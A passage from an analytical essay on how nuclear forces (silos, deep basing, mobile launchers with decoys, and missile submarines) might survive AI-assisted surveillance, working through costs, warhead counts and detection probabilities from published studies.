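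The scheme depended on the Soviet Union not finding out where the missiles were. The Office of Technology Assessment called this kind of concealment practically a new technology and thought doubts might remain even after successful tests. If the Soviet Union had learned the locations, it could have aimed two warheads at every missile with 400 warheads instead of 9,200. AI would probably make such a scheme riskier today, because machine learning can find small but regular differences between a loaded transporter and a decoy.

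The plan was also expensive. The Air Force estimated that it would cost about $33 billion, or at least $56 billion with inflation, according to *The MX Weapon System*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The lower figure is $165 million per missile, or about $7 million per shelter, including the missiles. In another report, GAO warned that nobody could yet predict how many shelters the United States would need or what they would cost. Construction might also have ruined thousands of square miles of rangeland. President Reagan dropped the plan in 1981, and the Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in old Minuteman silos.

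### Going deeper

If ordinary concrete can't protect missiles from more accurate attacks, a state can put them under hundreds of metres of rock, where even a direct hit on the surface may not destroy them. But the explosion can still block the exit, and the crew would have to clear it or dig a new one before launching. The Office of Technology Assessment expected several days to pass between a launch order and the launch.

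A delay of several days doesn't necessarily ruin a deterrent, because late retaliation can still be devastating. The delay may even make the world safer, since nobody can fire such a missile within minutes of a false alarm, and leaders have no reason to hand the decision to a machine for the sake of speed. But in the meantime, the attacker could watch for digging, bomb each new exit and keep attacking the communications the crews would need to receive the launch order.

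The United States is already working on weapons for hard and deeply buried targets. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon planned to start work in 2026 on a prototype air-delivered nuclear weapon, apparently for this purpose, and to complete it in 2029. CSIS adds that American conventional weapons have proved able to block access to deep sites. Deep basing therefore works best with many possible exits, which make an already large excavation more expensive.

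### Putting several warheads on each missile

A defender can also increase its firepower without building more silos. If each of the 320 missiles carried three warheads, the three missiles expected to survive an attack with two warheads per silo would carry about ten warheads in total instead of three. The extra warheads would also help the surviving missiles get through missile defences.

But each silo would then be a much more valuable target. An attacker that uses 640 warheads against single-warhead missiles destroys about 317, fewer than it uses. The same attack destroys about 950 warheads if each missile carries three, and more than 3,000 if each carries ten, as on the MX. This gives the attacker more reason to strike first and the defender more reason to launch on warning. Single warheads spread over many silos are safer in a crisis, though they cost more per warhead.

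### What silos, missiles and warheads cost

The best recent figures come from Sentinel, the American missile due to replace the Minuteman. In July 2024 the Pentagon put its cost at $141 billion. Kristensen and colleagues report that the Air Force plans to buy 659 missiles and deploy 400 of them, keeping the rest for tests and spares. That comes to about $214 million for each missile bought, or $350 million for each deployed. The total leaves out the new warhead, which could cost up to $14.8 billion, and the production of plutonium cores for it.

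These averages are a poor guide to the price of one extra silo, because they also cover missile development, new launch centres and a new communications network. The Air Force had planned to reuse the old silos and copper cables. It now expects to rebuild the silos and replace more than 7,500 miles of cable, and it has asked landowners near one base for an extra 100 feet of land to lay the new lines. The first 20 missiles were supposed to be ready in the 2029 fiscal year but may be delayed until 2033.

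China's costs are probably very different. It built new silo fields instead of rebuilding old ones while keeping a missile force on alert, and according to CSIS it built them for an existing missile type, the DF-31 class. Kristensen and colleagues say that China's silos use pre-cast concrete sections, a method the US Air Force was considering for Sentinel in January 2026. Chinese wages and suppliers' prices also differ, and China publishes no comparable accounts. Multiplying 320 silos by an American price would therefore give a poor estimate of China's costs.

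Pre-cast silos would probably be cheaper but weaker. In the earlier example, halving the pressure that a silo can withstand would raise one warhead's chance of destroying it from 90 percent to about 97.5 percent. An attack with one warhead per silo would then leave eight missiles instead of 32, and the attacker might save the second warhead. Cheap silos are a good investment only if they are strong enough that an attacker would still want to hit each one twice.

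The cost-exchange ratio depends heavily on whether the attacker has to buy new warheads. If the $14.8 billion paid for one new warhead for each of the 400 deployed Sentinels, each warhead would cost $37 million, and two would cost $74 million, not counting the missiles to carry them. A defender that could build and fill a silo for less than that would spend less than the attacker. But the United States has already paid for the roughly 1,930 warheads it has in storage. Until those run out, countering a new silo costs it little more than loading two of them onto missiles.

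### The attacker's reply: loading more warheads

Uploading means loading stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has up to 800 warheads for its land-based missiles and up to 1,920 for its submarines, about twice the number deployed on each. Uploading could add roughly 1,350 warheads, enough to aim two at each of 675 more silos. After using up its stored warheads, the United States would have to build new ones, and its nuclear weapons agency has admitted that it will miss its target of producing 80 plutonium warhead cores a year by 2030.

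The New START treaty limited how many strategic warheads the United States and Russia could deploy until it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A month earlier, Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that each country could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. Either increase would be much faster than digging several hundred silos.

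Submarines are probably the easiest place to start. A Trident missile can carry eight warheads but usually carries four or five. Each of the 14 American missile submarines also has four launch tubes that the Navy closed to comply with the treaty, and reopening them would make room for another 56 missiles. The land-based missiles need more work. *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, an article on American preparations in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, reports that some Minutemen would first need new platforms to carry and release several warheads. Adding warheads to the Minutemen would also make American silos more valuable targets for Russia.

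The evidence that the United States has begun uploading is thin. The Air Force command in charge of the missiles said in February that it was ready to load more warheads if ordered, which shows only that it had prepared. That month, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the government was considering expanding its nuclear deterrent. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) listed the United States among the countries that had decided to increase their arsenals. But in July Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian nuclear analyst, said in NSN's *Напоминание триады* that Washington had not yet decided on an increase, though he expected one. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), by an American naval officer, still described 20 of the 24 tubes on each submarine as operational.

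The United States has clearly prepared to upload, but there is no good public evidence that it has started. In the longer run it will have fewer missile tubes to fill. Howard calculates that the 12 Columbia-class submarines will have 192 tubes, compared with the 336 built into the present fleet.

Diplomacy could still slow the process. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. But that agreement alone doesn't limit anyone's warheads. New START's inspections and data exchanges have also ended, so rivals know less about how many warheads each American missile carries. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, predicts that the United States and Russia will fall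 back on worst-case assumptions about each other. A state deciding how many silos to dig would be wise to plan for the warheads the United States could load, whether or not it has loaded them.

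## Mobile launchers and decoys against AI-assisted search

Extra silos mostly use up an attacker's warheads, while mobile launchers can save missiles if the attacker doesn't know where they are when its weapons arrive. In peacetime, a launcher usually sits in a garrison, a fixed base with garages and workshops. In a crisis, its crew drives it out, hides it in a tunnel or under trees, and moves it again before a searcher can confirm its location. A satellite, drone or agent may eventually glimpse it, but the attacker then has to recognise it and strike before it leaves.

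A mobile launcher leaves more traces than a single truck would. A missile in a silo needs only an order to fire, but a mobile missile's crew also has to be told where and when to move and needs new aiming data after each move, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* explains. Guards follow in their own vehicles. Most countries also keep the warhead crew apart from the launch crew to prevent an unauthorised launch, which adds another group to move and direct. Much of the communication with these groups has to go by radio, because laying cables to a hiding place in advance can reveal it.

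According to the essay, searchers would exploit these traces with number-plate readers, hacked security cameras and the mobile phones of missile crews. Software would combine the sightings and send drones to the districts most likely to contain a launcher, much as Uber sends cars where it expects passengers. But these examples come from police forces and businesses, which can install cameras and sensors freely. A government that controls its own roads can close them, switch off cameras and take away its soldiers' phones. So although the essay makes a good case that convoys leave traces, its case that a foreign attacker could collect enough of them is weaker.

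### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a satellite sees a launcher on the move and then nobody sees it for 20 minutes. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the sighting. If it can drive in any direction, the attacker has to consider an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2 = \pi \times 20^2 \approx 1{,}257 \text{ square kilometres}$$

where *v* is the launcher's speed and *t* is the time since the last sighting. Because time is squared, 40 unseen minutes would quadruple the area.

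A long-range American missile today could not cut a mobile launcher's escape time much below 20 minutes. As Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, the missile releases its warheads about ten minutes into the half-hour flight, and they can't manoeuvre after that. Even if someone tracked the launcher continuously, they could send useful corrections only until the release. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such corrections, because an enemy might interfere with them or even divert the warhead. Without corrections, the launcher has the full half-hour, and the area it could reach grows to about 2,800 square kilometres.

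Roads make the attacker's job much easier, since a heavy launcher can't drive at 60 kilometres an hour through a forest or across a river. Suppose one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. It covers about 28 square kilometres, so bombarding the 20-kilometre circle takes at least 45 warheads, and more in practice because the blasts have to overlap. If the launcher has to stay on a single straight road, the attacker only has to cover a 40-kilometre stretch, which takes seven warheads. If it started at a crossroads, there are 80 kilometres of road to cover, which takes about 14. Bends help the attacker too, because a truck that drives 20 kilometres along a winding road ends up less than 20 kilometres from where it started.

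Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could reach other roads or leave the road after a warning. Against 50 well-separated launchers, an attacker using seven warheads on each would need 350, but one using 45 on each would need 2,250, more than the roughly 1,770 the United States has deployed. A defender can therefore make its launchers much harder to destroy, at very little cost, by choosing hiding places near junctions and firm open ground.

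The attacker can avoid bombarding whole areas if it has a weapon nearby. A drone that strikes two minutes after the last sighting has to search only about 13 square kilometres. But the drone has to survive over enemy territory until a launcher appears. Cruise missiles fired from a safe distance would need hours to reach launchers deep inside Russia or China.

### What satellites can watch, and at what price

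Lieber and Press estimated how well the United States could watch North Korea's roads, and Loss (2019) summarises their results in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Evenly spaced passes would come about 29 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive 29 kilometres. Four drones inside North Korean airspace and four outside it could close most of those gaps by watching about 97 percent of the roads continuously.

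This estimate covers only whether a sensor can see a road. Loss notes that it excludes the work of identifying launchers in the data. The drones inside North Korea would also have to survive its air defences, and China is about 80 times as large as North Korea.

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average they have over land about 30 percent of the time. Using hourly weather records, Fetter and Sankaran found that a camera satellite could have seen two American submarine bases and two bomber bases at the same time for less than 1 percent of the year. They conclude that even continuous camera coverage shouldn't pose a significant threat to nuclear forces.

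Radar works at night and through cloud. It can take detailed pictures or detect moving objects by how they shift the frequency of the echo. A search for moving objects misses a parked launcher, so the attacker needs both methods.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles. The network would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and $33 billion to $49 billion more to run for 20 years. It could have photographed a given area by radar, in enough detail to show objects about a metre across, only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing roughly $1 billion. Congress had already cancelled an earlier military programme for near-continuous radar coverage over concerns about cost.

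Radar satellites have since become much smaller. ICEYE, a Finnish company, has launched 18 that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. A SpaceX Falcon Heavy rocket can put one in orbit for about $130,000, or about $1,500 a kilogram, compared with about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of such satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

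But each small satellite covers only about a hundredth of the area a large one would have. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so matching the coverage of one large satellite would save at most about half, before inflation. Replacing all 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, for $44 billion to $88 billion. The larger network would also pass overhead more often and be harder to shoot down. For the cost to fall dramatically, the satellites would have to be mass-produced or better engineered, perhaps with AI's help. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each, and at that price 8,800 radar satellites would cost only $2.2 billion.

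### Telling launchers from trucks

Even if satellites photograph every vehicle, the attacker still has to tell launchers from trucks. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on roads with 100,000 trucks of similar size, and an image detector catches 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the trucks. It would produce about 99 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be launchers. Most alerts would be wrong even though the detector classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly, because trucks outnumber launchers 1,000 to 1.

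Checking alerts with a different type of sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If radio intercepts, for example, have the same error rates and make unrelated mistakes, they leave 98 launchers and ten trucks. Analysts can also check the alerts. If each of the original 1,099 alerts takes a minute, 55 analysts can check them all in 20 minutes, but by then a moving launcher could be 20 kilometres away unless something has tracked it. A thousand false alarms would therefore slow a well-equipped attacker but not necessarily stop it.

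Decoys are harder to remove because builders design them to fool the sensors. In the table, the defender adds 300 decoys, each with a 90 percent chance of passing as a launcher at each check.

| Vehicle | Number on the roads | Alerts after the first check | Alerts after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Ordinary trucks | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Decoys | 300 | 270 | 243 |

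The attacker now faces 351 apparent launchers, of which 28 percent are real. At seven warheads each, hitting all of them would take about 2,460 warheads, compared with about 760 without the decoys. If the decoys looked convincing but had only a 10 percent chance of fooling the radio check, 27 decoys would still pass as launchers, and the attack would need about 950 warheads. A dummy truck with no radio traffic or guards around it may therefore provide very little protection.

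False alarms also depend on how many vehicles the attacker has to check. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a detector that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for each real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. An attacker that knew which garrison a launcher had left, and when, might have only a thousand trucks to check. Even a detector that mistook 1 percent of them for launchers would then raise only ten false alarms.

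### Too few pictures of launchers

The example assumed that a detector could catch 99 percent of launchers. Loss and Johnson (2019) argue in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* that AI won't reach the near-perfect performance a disarming strike needs. Image-recognition software learns from labelled examples, and confirmed pictures of missile launchers are scarce, while pictures of commercial trucks are plentiful. Software trained to maximize accuracy will then tend to label launchers as trucks. With 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks, a program that labelled everything a truck would be 99.9 percent accurate and find no launchers. Adding artificially altered pictures of launchers to the training data would reduce the misses, but the software would then mistake more trucks for launchers.

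Loss and Johnson add that a vehicle's shape in a picture may not reveal what the vehicle does. A defender can also change how its launchers look or slip misleading pictures into the search software's training data. And because a disarming strike happens at most once, nobody can test the software under real conditions beforehand.

Kallenborn (2019) replied three weeks later in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*. He writes that image recognition would be only one part of a much larger intelligence effort. Spies, aircraft and drones would supply more training data and further evidence about each suspected launcher. People would check the software's results and use their knowledge of an enemy's habits to narrow the search. An attacker would need only one short period in which it could find all the launchers, perhaps with some luck.

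Kallenborn's objection to relying on image recognition alone is convincing. Engineers can also reduce the bias towards "truck" by penalising missed launchers more heavily during training, and image models have improved much since 2019. His argument about a single opportunity is less persuasive, because the attacker would have to recognise the moment across every region at once and be ready to strike before it passed. Kallenborn accepts that checking takes time, and he expects AI's effect on deterrence to be significant but not apocalyptic. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert in Monterey, questioned in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much surveillance data very reliably and deliver it in time.

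Loss and Johnson's argument about testing has held up better than their others. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile from pictures taken at a slant. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting a success rate of 90 percent. More varied training pictures might well fix this fault. But a defender may keep its best camouflage and decoys for wartime, in which case the attacker can't train its software on them beforehand.

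False confidence could also lead a government to attack when it shouldn't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early "hype" period in which users overestimate a technology. Loss and Johnson accept that a government might order a strike with an imperfect system that seemed good enough, especially if it also trusted its missile defences too much. They also warn that a state with a small arsenal might respond by delegating launch authority in advance or keeping its warheads with the missile units, which would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

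### Disguise, deception and silence

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also helps the side that deceives. The research that Fetter and Sankaran collect gives him some support. Carefully chosen changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. An image that fools one network often fools others, and a deceiver can create one without examining the target's software. In some experiments, altered physical objects, such as stop signs, also fooled networks. In 2020 a team defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this kind of deception, but it didn't find a method that always works. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can be sure of success.

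Fooling an image program in a laboratory is also much easier than fooling a whole intelligence service. A pattern painted on a launcher has to work from many angles and in different weather, and it may do nothing against radar. The defender can't test the pattern on the attacker's secret software, and the attacker can't test that software on the defender's wartime camouflage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, and either could be ahead when a crisis comes.

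The defender nevertheless has the easier task. Protecting one launcher in ten may be enough to deter an attack, while the attacker needs its software to work almost everywhere on the first attempt. Geist's argument is therefore sound with respect to the attacker's confidence. But AI-assisted deception may not reassure the defender, who can't tell how well it has worked. A government that fears its rival has seen through the decoys may still adopt launch on warning.

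Fetter and Sankaran think AI could be especially useful for radio deception. Generative AI could imitate a missile unit's transmissions, and they think a defender could simply and fairly cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Real units can also send very short bursts, change frequency, or use landlines and lasers. However, the more these units rely on radio silence, the harder it is for leaders to reach them with an order to launch or to cancel a launch. Leaders who worry about losing contact may predelegate launch authority, so radio silence works best alongside communications that can survive an attack.

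A state can also disguise its launchers as ordinary lorries instead of building decoys. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite pictures. But guards and warhead crews would have had to travel inconspicuously too. If an attacker learned of the scheme, it would also have a reason to treat ordinary lorries as nuclear targets.

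Tunnels hide launchers completely from satellites, but their entrances are fixed. An attacker that sees launchers go in can block the way out, as it can with deeply buried missiles. A short covered stretch of road with several exits may therefore protect a launcher better than a deep shelter with only one, because it interrupts the attacker's tracking without trapping the launcher.

A defender can also interfere with the sensors. Camouflage netting and changes in a launcher's appearance work against cameras, while jammers and radar-absorbing materials work against radar. Shooting down satellites is less promising against a network of thousands, and it is risky in a crisis because a rival might mistake the loss of its satellites for the start of a nuclear attack.

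Fetter and Sankaran give prices for the satellites but not for decoys or camouflage, so the cost-exchange ratio of a dummy launcher can only be roughly estimated. Each new Sentinel warhead may cost $37 million, so a decoy that drew seven new warheads would cost the attacker $259 million. Even if a convincing decoy with its own convoy cost $20 million, the ratio would be about 13 to 1 in the defender's favor. However, the attacker might already have spare warheads. It might also find a sensor that exposes every decoy of the same design, which could make 300 decoys worth $6 billion useless at once, so it is safer to build several designs than many copies of one.

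Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state should be able to counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that governments will trust those methods without also building more nuclear weapons.

### What happened in Iraq, Iran and Russia

In the 43-day Scud hunt of 1991, which did not use AI, American and allied aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile launchers, but nobody could confirm a single one. Special forces claimed roughly 20 more. According to an official American review that Loss quotes, most of these attacks did destroy something, but most or all of the objects now seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers to heat sensors and radar. Iraqi crews also drove off quickly after firing.

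Those roughly 100 claims illustrate the false-alarm problem well, but the hunt is a weak guide to present capabilities, for the reasons Long and Green give. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Scuds were likely to use and divided them into target zones. No Scuds appeared, so nobody learned how well the preparation would have worked.

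Israel had much more success against Iran in June 2025. It claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS reports that Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in each later wave. Israel had prepared for years, infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling attack drones into the country.

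That was a remarkable result for a conventional campaign, since most of the missiles never reached Israel's skies, but it would have been catastrophic for a nuclear disarming strike. If Israel destroyed 120 launchers and they were a third of the force, about 240 survived, and Iran kept firing while Israel hunted them. The campaign does show that good intelligence and weapons already in place can shorten the time between finding a launcher and hitting it. CSIS credits agents, infiltration and precise weapons, and doesn't mention AI, so the campaign provides little evidence of what image-recognition software can add.

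Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers the same month worked differently. Its security service spent 18 months planning the operation, hid small drones in cargo trucks and launched them near the airfields. The drones hit about 40 aircraft and, according to estimates that CSIS cites, may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. CSIS doesn't credit AI for this attack either. The bombers stood in the open at known bases, so the Ukrainians didn't need to search for them. They had to get cheap weapons close without being noticed, and the same method could work against a missile garrison.

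### Launchers in their garrisons

Mobility doesn't protect a launcher while it is parked in its garrison. Suppose 96 launchers are split evenly among eight garrisons. Two nuclear warheads per garrison, 16 in all, would probably destroy almost the whole force. If the same launchers were out on separate roads, an attacker that had just seen every one of them would need about 670 warheads, seven for each launcher. CSIS considers fixed garrisons highly vulnerable, and in its model of China's force, mobile missiles survive much better on high alert than in peacetime.

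A government can plan to send its launchers out when a crisis begins, but Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival able to see the preparations might attack before the launchers leave. Kallenborn points out that the rival might also misread the move, because dispersing weapons for protection can look like preparing to use them. Better surveillance makes dispersal more dangerous even if it can't track any launchers once they are on the road.

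Keeping some launchers out at all times reduces that danger. If a third of the 96 were always on the road, an attack on the garrisons would miss 32 missiles. The state wouldn't have to buy new weapons or give a machine authority over existing ones, but it would need more drivers, guards, fuel and repairs. It would also have to send nuclear warheads out with the missiles on ordinary days, when an accident or theft may be a more immediate risk than an enemy attack. Some governments may prefer to leave the warheads in storage and rely on having enough warning.

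## Submarine patrols against AI-assisted detection

Keeping some missiles away from base every day is difficult for an army but routine for a navy with missile submarines. This doesn't protect the boats in port. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) assumes that satellites can see any submarine in harbour or on the surface, so a surprise attack would probably destroy those boats along with the silos and garrisons. A second strike would then depend on the boats already submerged.

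### How many boats are at sea

One surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack. A Chinese Type 094 carries 12 missiles, so an attacker that destroyed every silo, mobile launcher and bomber but missed one submarine could still lose several cities.

But a submarine has to come back for food, repairs and a fresh crew, and every few years it spends many months in dock for an overhaul. The average number at sea is

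$$B = N(1-h)\,\frac{p}{p+r}$$

where *N* is the number of boats the navy owns, *h* is the share in overhaul, *p* is the length of a patrol and *r* is the time in port between patrols. With four boats, one of them in overhaul, and 70-day patrols followed by 70 days in port, the average is 1.5, so the navy usually has one or two boats at sea. Britain and France own four each and aim to keep at least one out at all times. Cutting the time in port to 35 days would raise the average to two.

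The table shows how an attacker's chance of finding every boat depends on how many are at sea.

| Boats at sea | 50% chance of finding each boat | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% | 92% |

The United States usually has at least eight boats at sea, so an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success against each would probably miss at least one. Against a single British boat, the same attacker would succeed nine times in ten. The estimate for the American boats assumes that the chances are independent, but boats of the same class share machinery, so a sensor that detects a noisy pump on one may detect it on all of them.

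### Finding a submarine and keeping track of it

Suppose 100 vessels search 10 million square kilometres of ocean for a submarine. Each travels at 20 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres, so together they can cover the whole area once in about ten days. That would be certain to find a stationary target, but a moving submarine may slip into water that the vessels have already searched. The chance of finding it in a random search is

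$$P = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where *t* is the time spent searching and *T* is the time needed to cover the area once. As Stefanick points out, reaching a 95 percent chance takes about three times as long as one full sweep, and reaching 99 percent takes more than four times as long. In the example, that means about a month and about seven weeks. If AI doubled the range at which each vessel could detect a submarine, the search would take half as long.

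Once found, a submarine is easier to hit than a truck in one respect, because it moves slowly. pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine 3.6 kilometres away. At 9 kilometres an hour, a submarine can travel only 4.5 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, so a handful of these weapons could cover every place it might have reached. Six hours after being found, it could be anywhere in an area of about 9,200 square kilometres, and the attacker would need more than 220 weapons.

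A disarming strike therefore requires a recent position for every boat at the same moment. An attacker that could locate each of eight boats 95 percent of the time would have all eight located at once only 66 percent of the time. It could wait for such a moment, but it would have to keep the rest of the attack ready to launch in the meantime.

False alarms make tracking harder still. Searching a large, noisy area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sensor has picked up a submarine or background noise. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 240 false alarms a day. Stefanick explains that tracking software can string false alarms together into convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. With too many false alarms, the software can lose the real submarines, however much computing power it has.

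### Sonar and seabed sensors

Passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones to pick up the sounds a submarine makes, is still the main way to find submarines. But the sea is noisy, and a more sensitive microphone also picks up more of that noise. Nuclear submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI can help separate a submarine's faint sounds from background noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new kinds of sonar and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. A warming ocean may cancel some of that improvement. In simulations for *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming shortens the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the North Atlantic and western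 Pacific.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at about 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret. AI could help separate a submarine's echo from other echoes, but it can't hide the pulse. The submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives them time to move away.

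Microphones on the seabed work best where submarines have to pass through a narrow gap. In deep water, differences in temperature and pressure can trap sound in a layer that carries it a long way. SOSUS, the American network that listened for Soviet submarines between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, relied on this effect, which doesn't occur in shallow coastal seas. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that commercial sensors are now common around such gaps and in the South China Sea, but he doesn't expect new sonar alone to make the oceans transparent.

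In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz accepts that sensors at chokepoints could give early warning of passing submarines. But he thinks monitoring even British and Chinese boats, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take many sensors, and that deploying so many would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. A line of sensors also shows only that a submarine has passed, so the attacker still has to follow it.

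### Radar, lasers and magnetism

Radar can't detect a submerged submarine directly, but it may pick up the slight disturbance the submarine leaves on the surface. AI could help distinguish that wake from ordinary waves. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect such traces in certain conditions, but he finds no evidence that it can reliably locate missile submarines moving slowly at great depth. The method is more promising in the shallow waters that Chinese and Russian submarines use, because submarines can't go as deep there.

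Lasers can detect a submarine directly because some blue and green light passes through seawater. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* reports that an American system has reached a depth of 200 metres, and Pimpale reports that China is developing one to reach 500. The extra depth is hard to reach because light fades quickly in seawater. If half the light disappears every 25 metres, about one part in 65,000 survives the return trip to 200 metres, but only about one in a trillion survives the trip to 500. Software can improve a weak signal, but it can't recover light that doesn't return. Clouds and sea ice also block lasers, though an attacker choosing when to strike could wait for clear weather.

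A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a conventional magnetometer can detect the distortion from a few hundred metres away. According to pimpale, China developed a superconducting version in 2017 that could work at 6 kilometres. But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so Coy (2025) calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive has only slightly more than twice the range. Extending the range from 500 metres to 6 kilometres would take a sensor about 1,700 times as sensitive. AI could filter out magnetic noise from waves, rocks and the aircraft carrying the sensor, but even a 6-kilometre range is more useful for confirming a submarine's position than for searching an ocean.

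Claims about quantum sensors need similar caution. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that a new Chinese quantum magnetometer matches the sensitivity of one used by NATO countries, costs less, and could help near the equator, where ordinary magnetometers have blind spots. That would make searching cheaper without extending the detection range much. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* casts doubt on claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer", because the radar would have a short range and be vulnerable to noise.

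The most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, tiny particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and pass through almost anything, which makes them very hard to detect. One large Japanese detector uses about 50,000 tons of water to catch a few. pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors far smaller, but admits that nobody yet knows whether this is physically possible.

### Drones that follow submarines

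An underwater drone could avoid having to search for a missile submarine by waiting outside its port and following it on patrol. Drones are cheaper than attack submarines, and AI could let them navigate and react without a crew. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether submarines can keep evading such drones in the long run.

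The main obstacles to trailing a submarine covertly with drones are speed, power and communication. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so a single drone has to manoeuvre around the submarine to locate it. To do this, it must be faster than the submarine and match its endurance, which most drones can't do. Several drones could compare directions instead, but their messages might reveal them. Stefanick thinks reliable covert trailing by drones is unlikely in the next decade or two.

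pimpale suggests small nuclear reactors to solve the power problem. Even so, an armada of nuclear-powered drones waiting outside a rival's naval bases would be hard to hide.

### Whether combining the methods would work

pimpale accepts that none of these methods would be enough alone and that no country today can find all of another's submarines. The essay's optimistic case is that strong AI could improve several of them together, because much of the work is software, and that a country with a large lead could build the surveillance network in two to four years. New submarines would take at least five to seven years even with AI's help. If those estimates are right and the defender has no other answer, it will be exposed for between one and five years.

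In a bolder forecast, a 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans could be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar in the twentieth century.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy accepts that a temporary window of vulnerability could open, as it did for Soviet submarines, but doubts that combining data would be enough. The attacker would need a huge number of drones and sensors, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. Horowitz also doubts that small drones could track submarines in real time. These doubts seem more convincing than pimpale's case for the next decade, since faster software development doesn't remove the need to build, place and protect the sensors.

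In *China's Burgeoning Undersea Sensor Net Aims to Turn the Ocean Transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a planned Chinese network with sensors at five levels, from the seabed to space. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together and shared their tracking data in real time. The exercise was useful practice, but it doesn't settle whether missile submarines can be found on patrol, because sharing data between friendly ships is much easier than finding a submarine whose crew is trying to hide.

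An attacker might not have to find every submarine if it could stop the launch order from reaching the rest. Only very low-frequency radio waves reach a submerged submarine, and the land stations that transmit them are large, fixed targets. The United States has aircraft that can take over, but pimpale says their signal is about a tenth as strong, which would make it easier to jam. Blocking the order would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it, but the threat could still tempt leaders to authorise captains in advance to launch, as Britain's sealed letters may do. Submarines can therefore reduce the pressure to launch quickly while adding to the pressure to give captains this authority.

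### What the defender can do and what it costs

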